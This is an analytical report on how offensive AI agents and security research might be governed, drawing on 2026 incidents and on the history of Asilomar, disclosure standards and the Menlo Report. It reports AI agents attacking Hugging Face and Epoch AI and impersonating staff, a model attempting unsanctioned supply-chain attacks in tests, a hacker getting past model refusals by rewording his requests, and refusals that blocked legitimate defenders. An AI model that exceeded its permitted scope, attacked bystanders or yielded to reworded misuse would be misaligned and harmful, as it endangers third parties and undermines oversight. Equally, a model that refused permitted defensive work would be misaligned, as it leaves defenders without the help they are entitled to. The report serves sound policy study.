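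Voluntary access can also disappear. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models without first giving them to AISI, which usually tests models before release. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to wait until American authorities had tested the models, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI still had some access, and on 28 September it published a critical finding about another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, which in simulations attempted unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. AISI can embarrass a company with findings like this only if it can get the model.

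At present, the company that owns a model is best placed to impose containment rules on outside testers. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to working without internet access by default and to verifying this before every evaluation. They would also commit to telling the model what is off limits, monitoring each run as it happens and ending any run that leaves its permitted scope. On its face, the request also covers AISI, so a company would be setting conditions for the government laboratory that examines it.

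Prosecutors are the only outside authority that can already compel a company to cooperate. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face incident, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. Legal liability gives laboratories a reason to be careful, but such an investigation begins only after harm has occurred and someone has noticed it. The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed the harm.

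### Objections to an outside enforcer

AISI's incident counts against the ideas that governments will do better than companies and that commercial pressure explains everything. A public laboratory with no product to sell took a risk that its own staff now think was wrong, and it missed the behaviour for three days. Supporters of an outside body can reply that AISI was both running the experiment and judging its own safeguards. The lesson would then be to separate the people who run dangerous tests from the people who inspect them, and to hold public laboratories to the same inspection. This is a good reply, but it makes the proposal more expensive, because it requires a separate group of inspectors with expertise comparable to AISI's. The inspectors would also have to show their evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against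 accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on institutional faith alone, and the same caution should apply to a regulator's certificate.

Disconnection has drawbacks. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it can understate what a model would let them do. If so, a strict rule could make a dangerous model look safe. It would also rule out studies like the ARTEMIS experiment, which had to use a university's live network. The letter's signatories anticipate some of this by treating disconnection as a starting point, with standards for wider access to follow. Anthropic will consider internet access for an evaluation if it and the tester can reliably detect and halt a model that leaves its permitted scope. AISI's experience suggests that less access would often be enough, since it was already using fine-grained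 network controls in all its other evaluations. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who bears the burden of proof. In the summer's tests, access was open unless somebody thought to close it, whereas an enforceable default would require whoever wanted it open to justify it.

The most practical objection is that the proposed body doesn't exist. The closest equivalent is a network of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, founded in 2024, which shares methods for evaluating AI but has no power over laboratories. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first best-practice document in July. China isn't a member, although Chinese companies make several of the leading open-weight models. If the White House did ask American companies to keep new models from Britain, a close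 ally and fellow member, then an international inspectorate with access to every laboratory is a long way off.

Supporters could begin with national regulators, as the American proposal does. But Happe and colleagues argue that a country which regulates alone drives the work abroad. Companies with large staffs, data centres and customers in one country can't move as easily as a small team with a laptop, but small teams can do harm too. In October, after the largest companies and AISI had announced their reforms, agents in an evaluation involving a firm called Trajectory Labs probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated staff. They accessed no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026). An examiner posted inside one of the big AI companies might never have seen that evaluation, or the worm that a university laboratory built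 in Toronto.

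## The case against shared restrictions

Opponents of shared restrictions argue first that codes of conduct and inspectors can't reach some people. Criminals don't submit papers to conferences or apply for vetted access, so restrictions barely hinder them, while defenders who comply lose time, tools or information. In 2026 opponents complained mostly about limits on access to AI models, because those were the restrictions they ran into at work.

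### Rules that bind the careful

The security researcher Joshua Saxe gives the fullest statement of the position in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He argues that attackers and defenders can both use a new model, so its effect depends on who adopts it faster and how. Defenders are more numerous, own far more processors and can check their software before anyone attacks it. They also have more to gain, because a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it chooses. Attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, because the makers' staff watch for abuse and open-weight models are only a few months behind.

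Saxe concludes that AI companies should offer their best cyber capabilities widely, monitor how customers use them and respond quickly to abuse. He accepts some control, but would catch misuse once it begins instead of restricting everyone beforehand.

Other security professionals had made a similar case in June, after a US government directive barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company took both offline days after releasing them. Security leaders, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, urged the government to reverse the decision (Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026)). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed Amazon's analysis of Fable and found only risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, also pose (Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI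 limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026)). The security executive Katie Moussouris argued that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)).

Critics of shared restrictions got their best example in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Leading American models refused to analyse data from the attack because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead, as Soni and Singh reported for Reuters.

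Attackers can find it easy to get around restrictions. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a modestly skilled hacker who used two closed models to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models he had permission to test his targets. In more than 1,000 sessions, one model flagged one violation and the other flagged nine, and each time he got past the refusal by rewording his request. Uren concludes that nobody can distinguish legitimate security work from crime without knowing the user's intent.

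That case weakens part of Saxe's argument, since the attacker relied on closed models and their makers' monitoring didn't prevent the break-ins. It also gives supporters of vetted access a good reply, which is that if a request doesn't reveal the user's intent, a company has to learn something about the user. Saxe's observation that AI had caused no sudden crisis is also dated. He published it on 1 July, and that month investigators documented the first ransomware operation that a language model carried out alone.

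### Publishing to force repair

The argument for full disclosure is much older than language models. Its supporters hold that a researcher who finds a flaw should publish the details. If only the software's maker knows about the flaw, the maker can put off repairing it. Publication leads customers to demand a fix and lets them protect themselves in the meantime, for example by switching off the affected feature.

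People also learn from published research. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* describes how one researcher would publish a technique, another would build a tool and a third would work out how to detect it. This taught beginners the trade and showed defenders what attacks they faced.

The argument depends on makers being slow because they are unwilling, so that pressure will speed them up. It also depends on users installing a fix before many attackers exploit the published flaw. If a maker wants to repair its software but can't keep up, publication helps attackers without speeding up the repair.

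Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software offers a way to test this. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for the year to 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
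| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Maintainers, the people who look after each project, had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Even a released fix doesn't protect users until they install it. More than 4,000 flaws that the outside firms had confirmed had also not yet been reported to maintainers. Only 1,862 of the reports concerned flaws the firms had confirmed, and the other 3,225 were sent without that check.

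VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, gives a lower count of 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Only 15 of them came after early September, while Anthropic's list of findings grew by nearly 12,000, but most of those new findings can't have reached a maintainer yet. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted the entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, whereas the figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. The larger figure is the better measure of repair. Neither count measures how long a repair takes, and the share of fixed flaws will rise as maintainers work through recent reports.

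The delay seems to come more from overload than from reluctance. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies the company's own human capacity to check findings as the bottleneck. At curl, a networking tool that billions of devices use, the security team received about ten new reports a day in October. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that all of the project's key maintainers are overloaded. Wrong reports also take up their time. According to VulnCheck, curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine.

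Repairs can go much faster when somebody provides the labour. Happe and colleagues report that Firefox received 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025. Cornelißen's small project checked each of its 120 findings before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He is describing his own service, but the result fits the view that maintainers respond well to verified reports. Full disclosure therefore makes most sense against a company that has the staff to fix a flaw but won't, and it is a poor way to treat volunteers who are already working as fast as they can.

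Since 26 October, curl's maintainers have required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, and they keep only high and critical ones private. More than 90% of past submissions fell below the high category, so most of the project's security work now happens in the open. Stenberg wants outsiders to help assess reports and write the advisories, but he limits public reporting to flaws that would do less damage if an attacker read about them first. A common guideline could separate public from private reports at the same level of severity.

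A rise in duplicate findings supports the opponents of secrecy. Between 8 September and 2 November, the number of findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to 1,670. If other people keep finding the same flaws, some attackers probably will too, and a long period of secrecy protects users less than it once did. VulnCheck has so far seen attackers exploit only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, but this is weak evidence about the effects of full disclosure, because Anthropic normally reports flaws privately first.

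### The export control on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement's control on intrusion software shows how a restriction aimed at abuse can restrict defenders. The Arrangement's 41 member countries (by Hoffman's count in *Unsuitable addendum*) agreed on the control in December 2013 to limit the trade in spyware that governments used for surveillance.

The drafters apparently tried to spare researchers. They left intrusion software itself uncontrolled so that people could still exchange malware samples, but they controlled the products used to create, deliver and operate it, and the technology for developing it. They defined intrusion software as software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections in order to take data or change how a program runs. This definition covers spyware, but also an exploit that a penetration tester writes to prove that a flaw is real.

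The dispute grew when the United States tried to put the control into law. On 20 May 2015, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. The law firm Steptoe explained that, for many products, the draft would impose new licensing requirements and rule out most of the usual exceptions. Threatpost reported that Randy Wheeler, the agency's director, said the draft would control the development and testing of exploits but not the search for vulnerabilities. Penetration testers ordinarily do both, so the draft would have controlled only part of their job.

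Jim Langevin, a member of Congress, warned that a company might need a licence to share a flaw among its own employees if one was a foreign national. Cisco objected that security firms depended on teams in several countries (Defense Daily's *Congressman, industry and NGOs warn U.S. cyber proposals on Wassenaar too broad*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, pointed out that Britain's version did not cover vulnerability reporting or fuzzing, while the American draft might cover both (EFF (2015)). Some of the damage therefore came from the American drafting rather than the international agreement.

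Not everyone outside government opposed the draft. Privacy International, in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), welcomed the agency's June clarification and concluded that the rule would not restrict researching, developing or selling exploits. The Dartmouth security researcher Sergey Bratus (2015) replied to the agency in July that the wording was still too broad and too vague after the clarification. The wording thus left two well-informed readers disagreeing about whether the rule covered a researcher's daily work, which is a serious fault in a law.

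The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in late July, after Symantec, FireEye, Cisco and Google criticised it (eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*). The international text took much longer to change. In December 2017 the member states exempted technology that people share to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack.

The American draft went through public comment before it could take effect, and it lasted about two months. States had settled the international wording among themselves, and correcting it took four years. It is therefore much easier to fix the wording by consulting practitioners before the parties agree on a text. The companies that protested had products to sell, but the eventual exemptions addressed a real fault. A narrower control on spyware tools survived, so the episode offers little support for having no rules.

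A forum could make the same mistake even if no government were involved. If a few large AI companies wrote a disclosure guideline by themselves, they could easily overlook the volunteers who have to deal with the reports.

### What open-weight models put out of reach

Developers can screen requests to a closed model, but they can't see requests to an open-weight model that someone runs locally. The model may still refuse some tasks, but users can modify it to remove the refusals. A guideline that companies should screen their customers has no effect on these users.

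Uren believes this makes restrictions on access pointless. He calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. This was not yet possible when he wrote in June. He cites an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model released about two months after the leading closed models it was compared with. Kimi did well on structured security tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

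Screening still gains some time because of the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, defends OpenAI's restricted release of a specialised security model because it gives large software vendors a head start in checking their products. The value of that head start depends on how many flaws defenders fix before it ends. Judging by the repair figures, much of it may be wasted unless maintainers get more help.

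The case for containment rules doesn't depend on having a head start over criminals. During the summer, AI companies' agents broke into organisations that the companies meant no harm. Criminals can download a model, but that gives the companies no reason to leave their own networks open. Happe and colleagues similarly call human oversight a safety measure because it helps honest operators avoid accidents, even though it won't stop anyone who wants to do damage. Rules on reporting near misses protect bystanders in the same way.

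Saxe and Uren argue against restricting access to models, but not against containment. Open-weight models strengthen the case for containment, because a laboratory can now run a dangerous agent without any AI company watching, as the Toronto team did with its worm. They also make containment harder to enforce. Anthropic can set conditions for outside testers who need its unreleased models, but nobody can set conditions for a team that has downloaded its own model.

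Redaction is harder to defend than containment. Leaving a step out of a paper protects little if a model can supply that step, and the hacker in Uren's account often gave only vague instructions and let the model fill in the rest. Supporters can reply that redaction only has to slow down copying, and that defenders lose little if they can get the full details on request. This is true when a model can't easily reconstruct the missing part and honest researchers have a reasonable chance of getting it, which depends on who handles the requests.

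### Who does the vetting

In November 2026 a product engineer asked Anthropic's Claude to look for security problems in software he was responsible for. Claude found one that needed a single changed line, and then Anthropic's safeguards stopped the work. In his blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the engineer, techtipsy, complains that to get an exemption he would have to show identification, wait several business days and give up any special terms on data retention, and that the company might still refuse. He also points out that criminals don't ask for approval.

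Vetting doesn't always end the refusals either. Verified professionals say the same request can get a full answer one day and a refusal the next, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026). Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, says it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. Some teams have moved to open-weight models on their own machines. The firm Crowdfense did so partly for confidentiality, since an unpublished flaw can be worth millions of dollars. Easier vetting alone would therefore not bring all of these users back.

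The companies accept some of this criticism. OpenAI concedes in *Trusted Access for Cyber* that restrictions have created friction for people working in good faith. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), it says that access should reach defenders broadly but grow with trust and safeguards, and it includes open-source security teams among the first participants. In October Anthropic reorganised its vetted access into three tiers (Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). The engineer complained a month later, so the new tiers had not solved his problem.

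A deeper objection concerns the power of the companies that decide who gets access. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to an early version of Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and by early June the company had admitted more than 200 companies and governments. Such a company can influence who competes with its security products and who studies the dangers of its models. If a forum of the same companies wrote vetted access into a common guideline, newcomers might need a competitor's permission to do what the field regarded as responsible research. None of these complaints documents a company turning away a rival to protect its business, but they show how much defenders already depend on a few companies' decisions.

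That dependence is greatest for people without a large employer. O'Shei warns that vetted corporate accounts help companies that can afford compliance contracts, while independent maintainers of the software those companies use go without access. Anthropic now offers to scan open-source projects for free, which answers part of the objection. But a scan gives maintainers a list of possible flaws, and many of them lack the time to check it.

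Letting governments decide would create other difficulties. The American directive in June sorted users by nationality, much as the Wassenaar draft would have done inside companies. Happe and colleagues note that the White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos, and that most closed models come from the United States or China. Researchers elsewhere would therefore need approval from a foreign company, a foreign government or both.

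RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes between the kinds of access that governments, independent evaluators and security researchers need. These differences affect who should control access. An evaluator looking for faults in a model shouldn't depend on its maker's goodwill, while a maintainer with a flaw to fix mostly needs a quick answer.

Happe and colleagues generally favour open-weight models because they help defenders and are more transparent. But they recommend closed release with thorough identity checks for models with offensive capabilities, so even authors who worry about gatekeepers accept some vetting. A guideline could make vetting fairer by requiring companies to publish their criteria, decide within a fixed time and let rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the company. It could not force a company to give its model to someone it distrusts.

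## What earlier meetings and forums achieved

Scientists and security researchers have tried before to write common rules for risky work, and their attempts offer some evidence of whether a forum can agree on rules specific enough to follow. Three attempts are close to the problem of AI agents: a 1975 conference on genetic engineering, a long effort to agree on how to report software flaws, and a 2012 report on the ethics of computer research. Their results differed greatly, mostly because of who was ready to enforce the rules.

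### The pause before Asilomar

The Asilomar conference dealt with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory called him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Within two years a new enzyme had made splicing much easier. Scientists at a meeting in June 1973 voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge.

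In a July 1974 letter, Berg's committee asked scientists throughout the world to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose laboratories had developed the splicing method, also signed the letter, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. The committee had no power to stop anyone, but scientists kept to the pause until the conference in February 1975, according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson became director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) later in 1975, so he was writing partly about his own work.

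Fredrickson also describes a smaller agreement that worked less well. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, had bred hybrid viruses that other laboratories wanted. He would share them only if the recipients acknowledged the possible hazards and took precautions, an early form of vetted access. The NIH came to require a signed memorandum, but a number of recipients didn't keep to it.

### Matching containment to risk

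The organisers kept the Asilomar conference small. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. Berg chose the final list himself. Apart from the journalists and a few lawyers, almost all the participants were scientists, most of them leading molecular biologists.

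The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* records agreement that most experiments could resume if containment matched the estimated risk, and it sets out four levels of containment. The lowest level required little more than the usual practices of a hospital laboratory, such as wearing lab coats and not eating at the bench. The low-risk level added restricted entry, and safety cabinets for work that produced fine droplets. For moderate risk, scientists had to wear gloves when handling infectious material, keep the room's air pressure below that outside, and use bacteria and carrier DNA that multiplied poorly outside the laboratory. The highest level required airlocks, showers on leaving and treatment of the exhaust air.

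The scientists then assigned types of experiments to these levels. Splicing DNA between bacteria that already exchange genes in nature could go ahead at the lowest level. DNA from warm-blooded animals might contain unknown viruses, so it needed moderate containment and weakened bacteria. Some experiments had to wait, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make a harmful product.

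These rules were specific enough that an inspector could detect a violation by looking for an airlock or measuring a culture. The participants knew very little about the hazard when they wrote them, and they called the assignments interim. A forum can therefore write a usable rule before it has good data, provided that it also plans to revise the rule.

The weakened bacteria were the most original part. Physical barriers can fail, so the scientists also wanted organisms that would die if they escaped. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, led a session on the idea, and one group stayed up that night to design a safer virus for carrying DNA. The meeting produced new safety methods as well as rules about existing ones.

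### How they reached agreement

Of the three working groups assigned to prepare drafts, the one on plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria exchange, brought a long and cautious report. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted that they probably had too little. This exchange suggests that the people who run experiments do not always see the hazards first. The molecular biologists knew how to splice DNA but knew less than others about how diseases spread. A forum on offensive agents could have a similar gap if it invited the people who build agents but not those who run hospital or factory networks.

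On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained how an injured person might sue, and one of them suggested that the secretary of labor could gain authority over the experiments. According to Fredrickson, this strengthened the scientists' resolve to show they could finish the job themselves. The organisers wrote a provisional statement overnight. The next day the participants argued over it section by section and approved it by a show of hands, with four or five people against. One of them, Cohen, protested that he couldn't support a statement without seeing its wording. James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause, also voted no.

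The lawyers' evening matters for the dispute between self-regulation and outside enforcement because the scientists wrote their own rules while expecting that somebody else would write them if they failed.

### From a vote to a condition of funding

The conference could not enforce its statement and only urged scientists to follow it until national authorities issued their own codes. The organisers had drafted a section on monitoring compliance, but the participants never discussed it, so Berg and colleagues left it out of the final statement. They sent the academy a separate outline of how monitoring might work.

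The NIH provided a way to enforce the conference's recommendations. The day after the conference, the agency's new advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976, after 16 months of public meetings and three versions. NIH (1976) described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They applied to the agency's own laboratories and to its roughly 25,000 grantees and contractors. The agency also planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe the containment they used.

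Other federal agencies then agreed to require the researchers they funded to follow the same rules, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The guidelines were not law, but a scientist who ignored them could lose a grant. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* gives both professional duty and fear of losing money as reasons scientists complied. Canada and several western European countries also adopted the guidelines.

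As NIH director, Fredrickson preferred guidelines to legislation because he could revise them more easily. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, but none passed. In January 1979 the NIH relaxed its containment requirements for work with E. coli, after such experiments had caused no harm. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the agency paying for most of the research was also regulating it. The NIH later added members of the public to its advisory committee. This eased the political conflict, but the NIH still regulated the research it funded.

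Nobody can tell from this history how much harm the rules prevented. No engineered microbe caused an epidemic, but scientists concluded within a few years that the laboratory strain of E. coli was very unlikely to become dangerous. If the hazard was small, careless laboratories would probably have had a good safety record too. Asilomar is strong evidence that a forum can write specific rules and that a funder can make people follow them, but much weaker evidence that such rules contain a serious threat.

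Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that the meeting's legacy is its model of scientific self-regulation, not its particular rules. That may be true of its reputation, but the rules mattered a great deal in practice because the NIH could make them conditions for a grant, which it couldn't have done with a general promise to be responsible.

### What the agenda left out

The organisers reached agreement partly by narrowing the subject to accidents. In his opening remarks, David Baltimore, a virologist and one of the organisers, ruled out discussion of biological weapons, although he thought the technique might be the most potent one available for making them. The plasmid group had wanted the conference to call for a treaty against altering microbes for military use. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, relates that the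 organisers dropped this call because opinion was divided and some participants saw the matter as one of free inquiry. The conference settled for a statement that scientists should not do certain experiments with the containment then available.

Diplomats dealt with weapons separately. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after the conference, and in 1980 its members confirmed that it covered recombinant DNA. The Soviet Union, which had joined, had already begun a secret programme to use the technique for weapons. No code written at Asilomar would have stopped it. But the conference's omission of weapons shows that accidents are easier for a forum to address than misuse. Everyone there wanted to avoid an accident, whereas a rule against misuse would have required them to agree on which research nobody should do.

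The public was also largely absent. Science for the People, a left-wing group that included molecular biologists, sent an open letter arguing that scientists should not make such decisions without public participation. The organisers handed out copies, but participants never formally discussed it. Earlier in the decade, scientists and the public had debated whether anyone should alter human beings. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* traces how attention moved after Asilomar to accidental releases and who should regulate research.

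These questions came up again at the local level in the summer of 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, halted recombinant DNA work for three months and appointed a review board of residents. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the city followed the board's advice and passed an ordinance in 1977, within two years of the Asilomar conference. The ordinance required strict conformity with the NIH guidelines, which had been voluntary, and banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment.

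The ordinance also applied to companies, which the NIH could not control through grants. The National Library of Medicine reports that federal agencies used other powers to make the few private laboratories comply. But Scheffler says the guidelines did not cover companies without federal money, and his account better explains why their choice of town mattered so much. Some Californian firms settled where they expected lenient treatment. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and co-founder of the biotechnology firm Biogen, feared delays in Cambridge and did important cloning experiments in Britain. This supports the warning by Happe and colleagues that strict local rules send work elsewhere.

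But Biogen later chose Cambridge for its American laboratory because it wanted to be near the universities and preferred a city with settled rules to neighbouring towns that might still ban the work. Biogen helped the city write a revised ordinance in 1981, accepting inspections and health monitoring but resisting a full public review of its permit each year. When a technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink in 1982, the company's president had to answer to city officials. Some companies will therefore accept a binding rule in exchange for certainty, especially if they have already decided where they need to locate.

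### A disclosure standard without a home

People who dealt with software flaws had no common funder, and their interests conflicted. In a 2001 essay, Scott Culp, head of Microsoft's security response centre, condemned "information anarchy" in the reporting of flaws. After discussions at a Microsoft conference that November, two security researchers drafted a standard, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002), and submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet.

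Their draft was at least as detailed as the Asilomar statement. It divided the process into seven phases, from the introduction of a flaw to the follow-up after a fix, and gave duties to software makers, customers, people who report flaws, intermediaries and the wider security community. Makers had to offer a way to report flaws that non-customers could use. The person reporting a flaw was supposed to check that it was real and new. *Security Bug Disclosure Standard Dead In The Water* (McWilliams, 2002) gives the main time limits as seven days for makers to acknowledge a report and 30 days for the finder to wait before publishing details.

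Christey and Wysopal wrote that some makers ignored reports or fixed flaws secretly to avoid bad publicity, and that people reported flaws for reasons ranging from altruism to fame and malice. A standard had to work for all of them. The Bulgarian security consultant Georgi Guninski objected that makers could use such a standard to call researchers irresponsible and distract attention from their own faulty products. The draft acknowledged help from the security chiefs of Microsoft and Oracle, which did little to reassure critics like Guninski.

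The authors withdrew the draft on 18 March 2002, about a month after submitting it. Fisher (2002), in *Security Proposal in Jeopardy*, explains that the leaders of the IETF's security work thought the draft fell outside the body's mission of developing technical standards. Christey saw no way to reach consensus on that point, whatever the merits of the text. Two people in security had written specific rules within months, so the attempt doesn't show that people in the field are unable to do so. They took the rules to a forum with authority over technical protocols but no mandate to govern how people behave, and critics also disputed the content.

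The withdrawn draft still had some influence. In September 2002 Florian Weimer complained on the IETF's mailing list that people were citing it a lot. Coombs (2002) quoted Weimer's message in his reply, *Status of draft-christey-wysopal-vuln-disclosure-00.txt*. Readers could easily mistake the draft for a standard because they found it at the IETF's own web address.

Christey had promised to find another forum or create one. Later in 2002, Microsoft, Oracle, Symantec, Wysopal's employer @stake and several other companies formed the Organization for Internet Safety. It published guidelines in 2003 that again set out duties for finders and makers. Companies now had a forum with the right mandate, but it had no authority over independent researchers, many of whom distrusted rules written by the firms whose products' flaws they exposed. The group revised its guidelines in 2004 and then gradually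 became inactive.

### Why one company's deadline spread

In 2014 Google started Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. The team gave every software maker 90 days to fix a flaw and then published the details, whether or not a fix was ready. In January 2015 it published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release a fix. Microsoft protested, and the next month Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for makers with a fix already scheduled. Ninety days has since become a common default among researchers who report flaws.

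Google could enforce its deadline without anyone's agreement, because it held information that makers wanted to keep private and could publish it. The 2002 draft depended on several groups doing their part, and anyone who ignored it faced only criticism. A single deadline is also easier to copy than a seven-phase process. Researchers could adopt it without joining an organisation, and makers could see exactly when it would expire.

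Google's size also helped the rule spread. A company can threaten a lone researcher with a lawsuit, but it would hesitate to threaten Google. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the rule's adoption came from its appeal and how much from Google's power. Wide use doesn't show that 90 days is the right period, especially for overloaded volunteers.

The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 was not published until 2014, about twelve years after Christey and Wysopal wrote their 2002 draft. The standard, revised in 2018, covers how makers should receive vulnerability reports and publish advisories, much of which was already in the draft. It sets no universal deadline for a fix. Customers can ask suppliers to follow it, which gives it some commercial force.

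AI companies already have some of the leverage that Google had, since they set the terms for outside testers. A rule like Anthropic's default of no internet access could therefore spread before any forum agreed on it. But it would have the same weakness as Google's rule, because the company alone decides what is fair.

### The Menlo Report

In 2009 the US Department of Homeland Security convened a working group of computer scientists, lawyers and ethicists, and in 2012 it published their guidance on research into information and communication technology as the Menlo Report. The group adapted the Belmont Report of 1979, which set out principles for American research on human subjects. Those principles fitted computer research badly because it often affects people who never enrolled in a study. For example, researchers study networks of hijacked computers without the owners' knowledge.

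The Menlo Report has four principles:

- **Respect for persons:** researchers should seek consent where they can and consider everyone their work affects, including people who are not its subjects.
- **Beneficence:** they should weigh the likely harms and benefits and reduce the harms.
- **Justice:** they should distribute the burdens and benefits of research fairly.
- **Respect for law and public interest:** they should obey the law, be open about their methods and answer for the results.

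The first three principles come from the Belmont Report, and the working group added the fourth. All four apply to offensive agents. A team that releases an agent has to consider the people whose computers someone else might attack with it, even though those people have no connection with the experiment.

The principles are too broad for anyone to check compliance directly. Two careful reviewers could accept all four and still disagree about whether a team should publish its code, so others had to turn the principles into requirements. Craig Partridge and Mark Allman used them to work out what an ethics section should contain in a paper on internet measurement. By 2026, four of the six leading security conferences that Happe and Cito examined referred to the report, directly or indirectly, in their ethics rules.

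This translation has left gaps. Happe and Cito audited 54 papers on offensive agents using the Menlo principles and the conferences' rules. They added their own question about whether the researchers had considered the effect of future models, which none of the six conferences directly asks for. Only two papers included a warning that better models would make the agent easier to abuse. The Menlo principle of beneficence, published in 2012, can cover later harm, but it won't prompt many authors to consider that harm unless somebody adds a question about it to a form.

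### Conditions that recur

| Attempt | Who wrote the text | What it contained | Who could enforce it | How long adoption took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 1975 | Invited scientists | Four containment levels and a list of deferred experiments | The NIH and other funders | One day for interim rules, 16 months for full guidelines |
| IETF draft, 2002 | Two security researchers, with advice from companies | Duties and time limits for each party | Nobody | Withdrawn after about a month |
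| Organization for Internet Safety, 2003 | Software and security companies | Duties for finders and makers | Nobody outside the group | Limited adoption |
| Project Zero, 2014 | Google | A 90-day deadline | Google, by publishing | Immediate at Google, several years elsewhere |
| Menlo Report, 2012 | A group convened by the US government | Four principles | Conferences, by rejecting papers | Up to 14 years |

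Having a concrete hazard helped the participants at Asilomar, who could all picture a tumour virus in a gut bacterium and design barriers against it. The Menlo group had to cover everything from network measurement to criminal software, which helps to explain why it wrote general principles.

It also helped that the field was new and small enough for a conference of about 150 people to include many of its leading laboratories, and that the inventors of the method had joined the pause. In 2002, by contrast, anyone with a computer could find a software flaw, so the people at a meeting could not claim to represent those whose behaviour they wanted to change.

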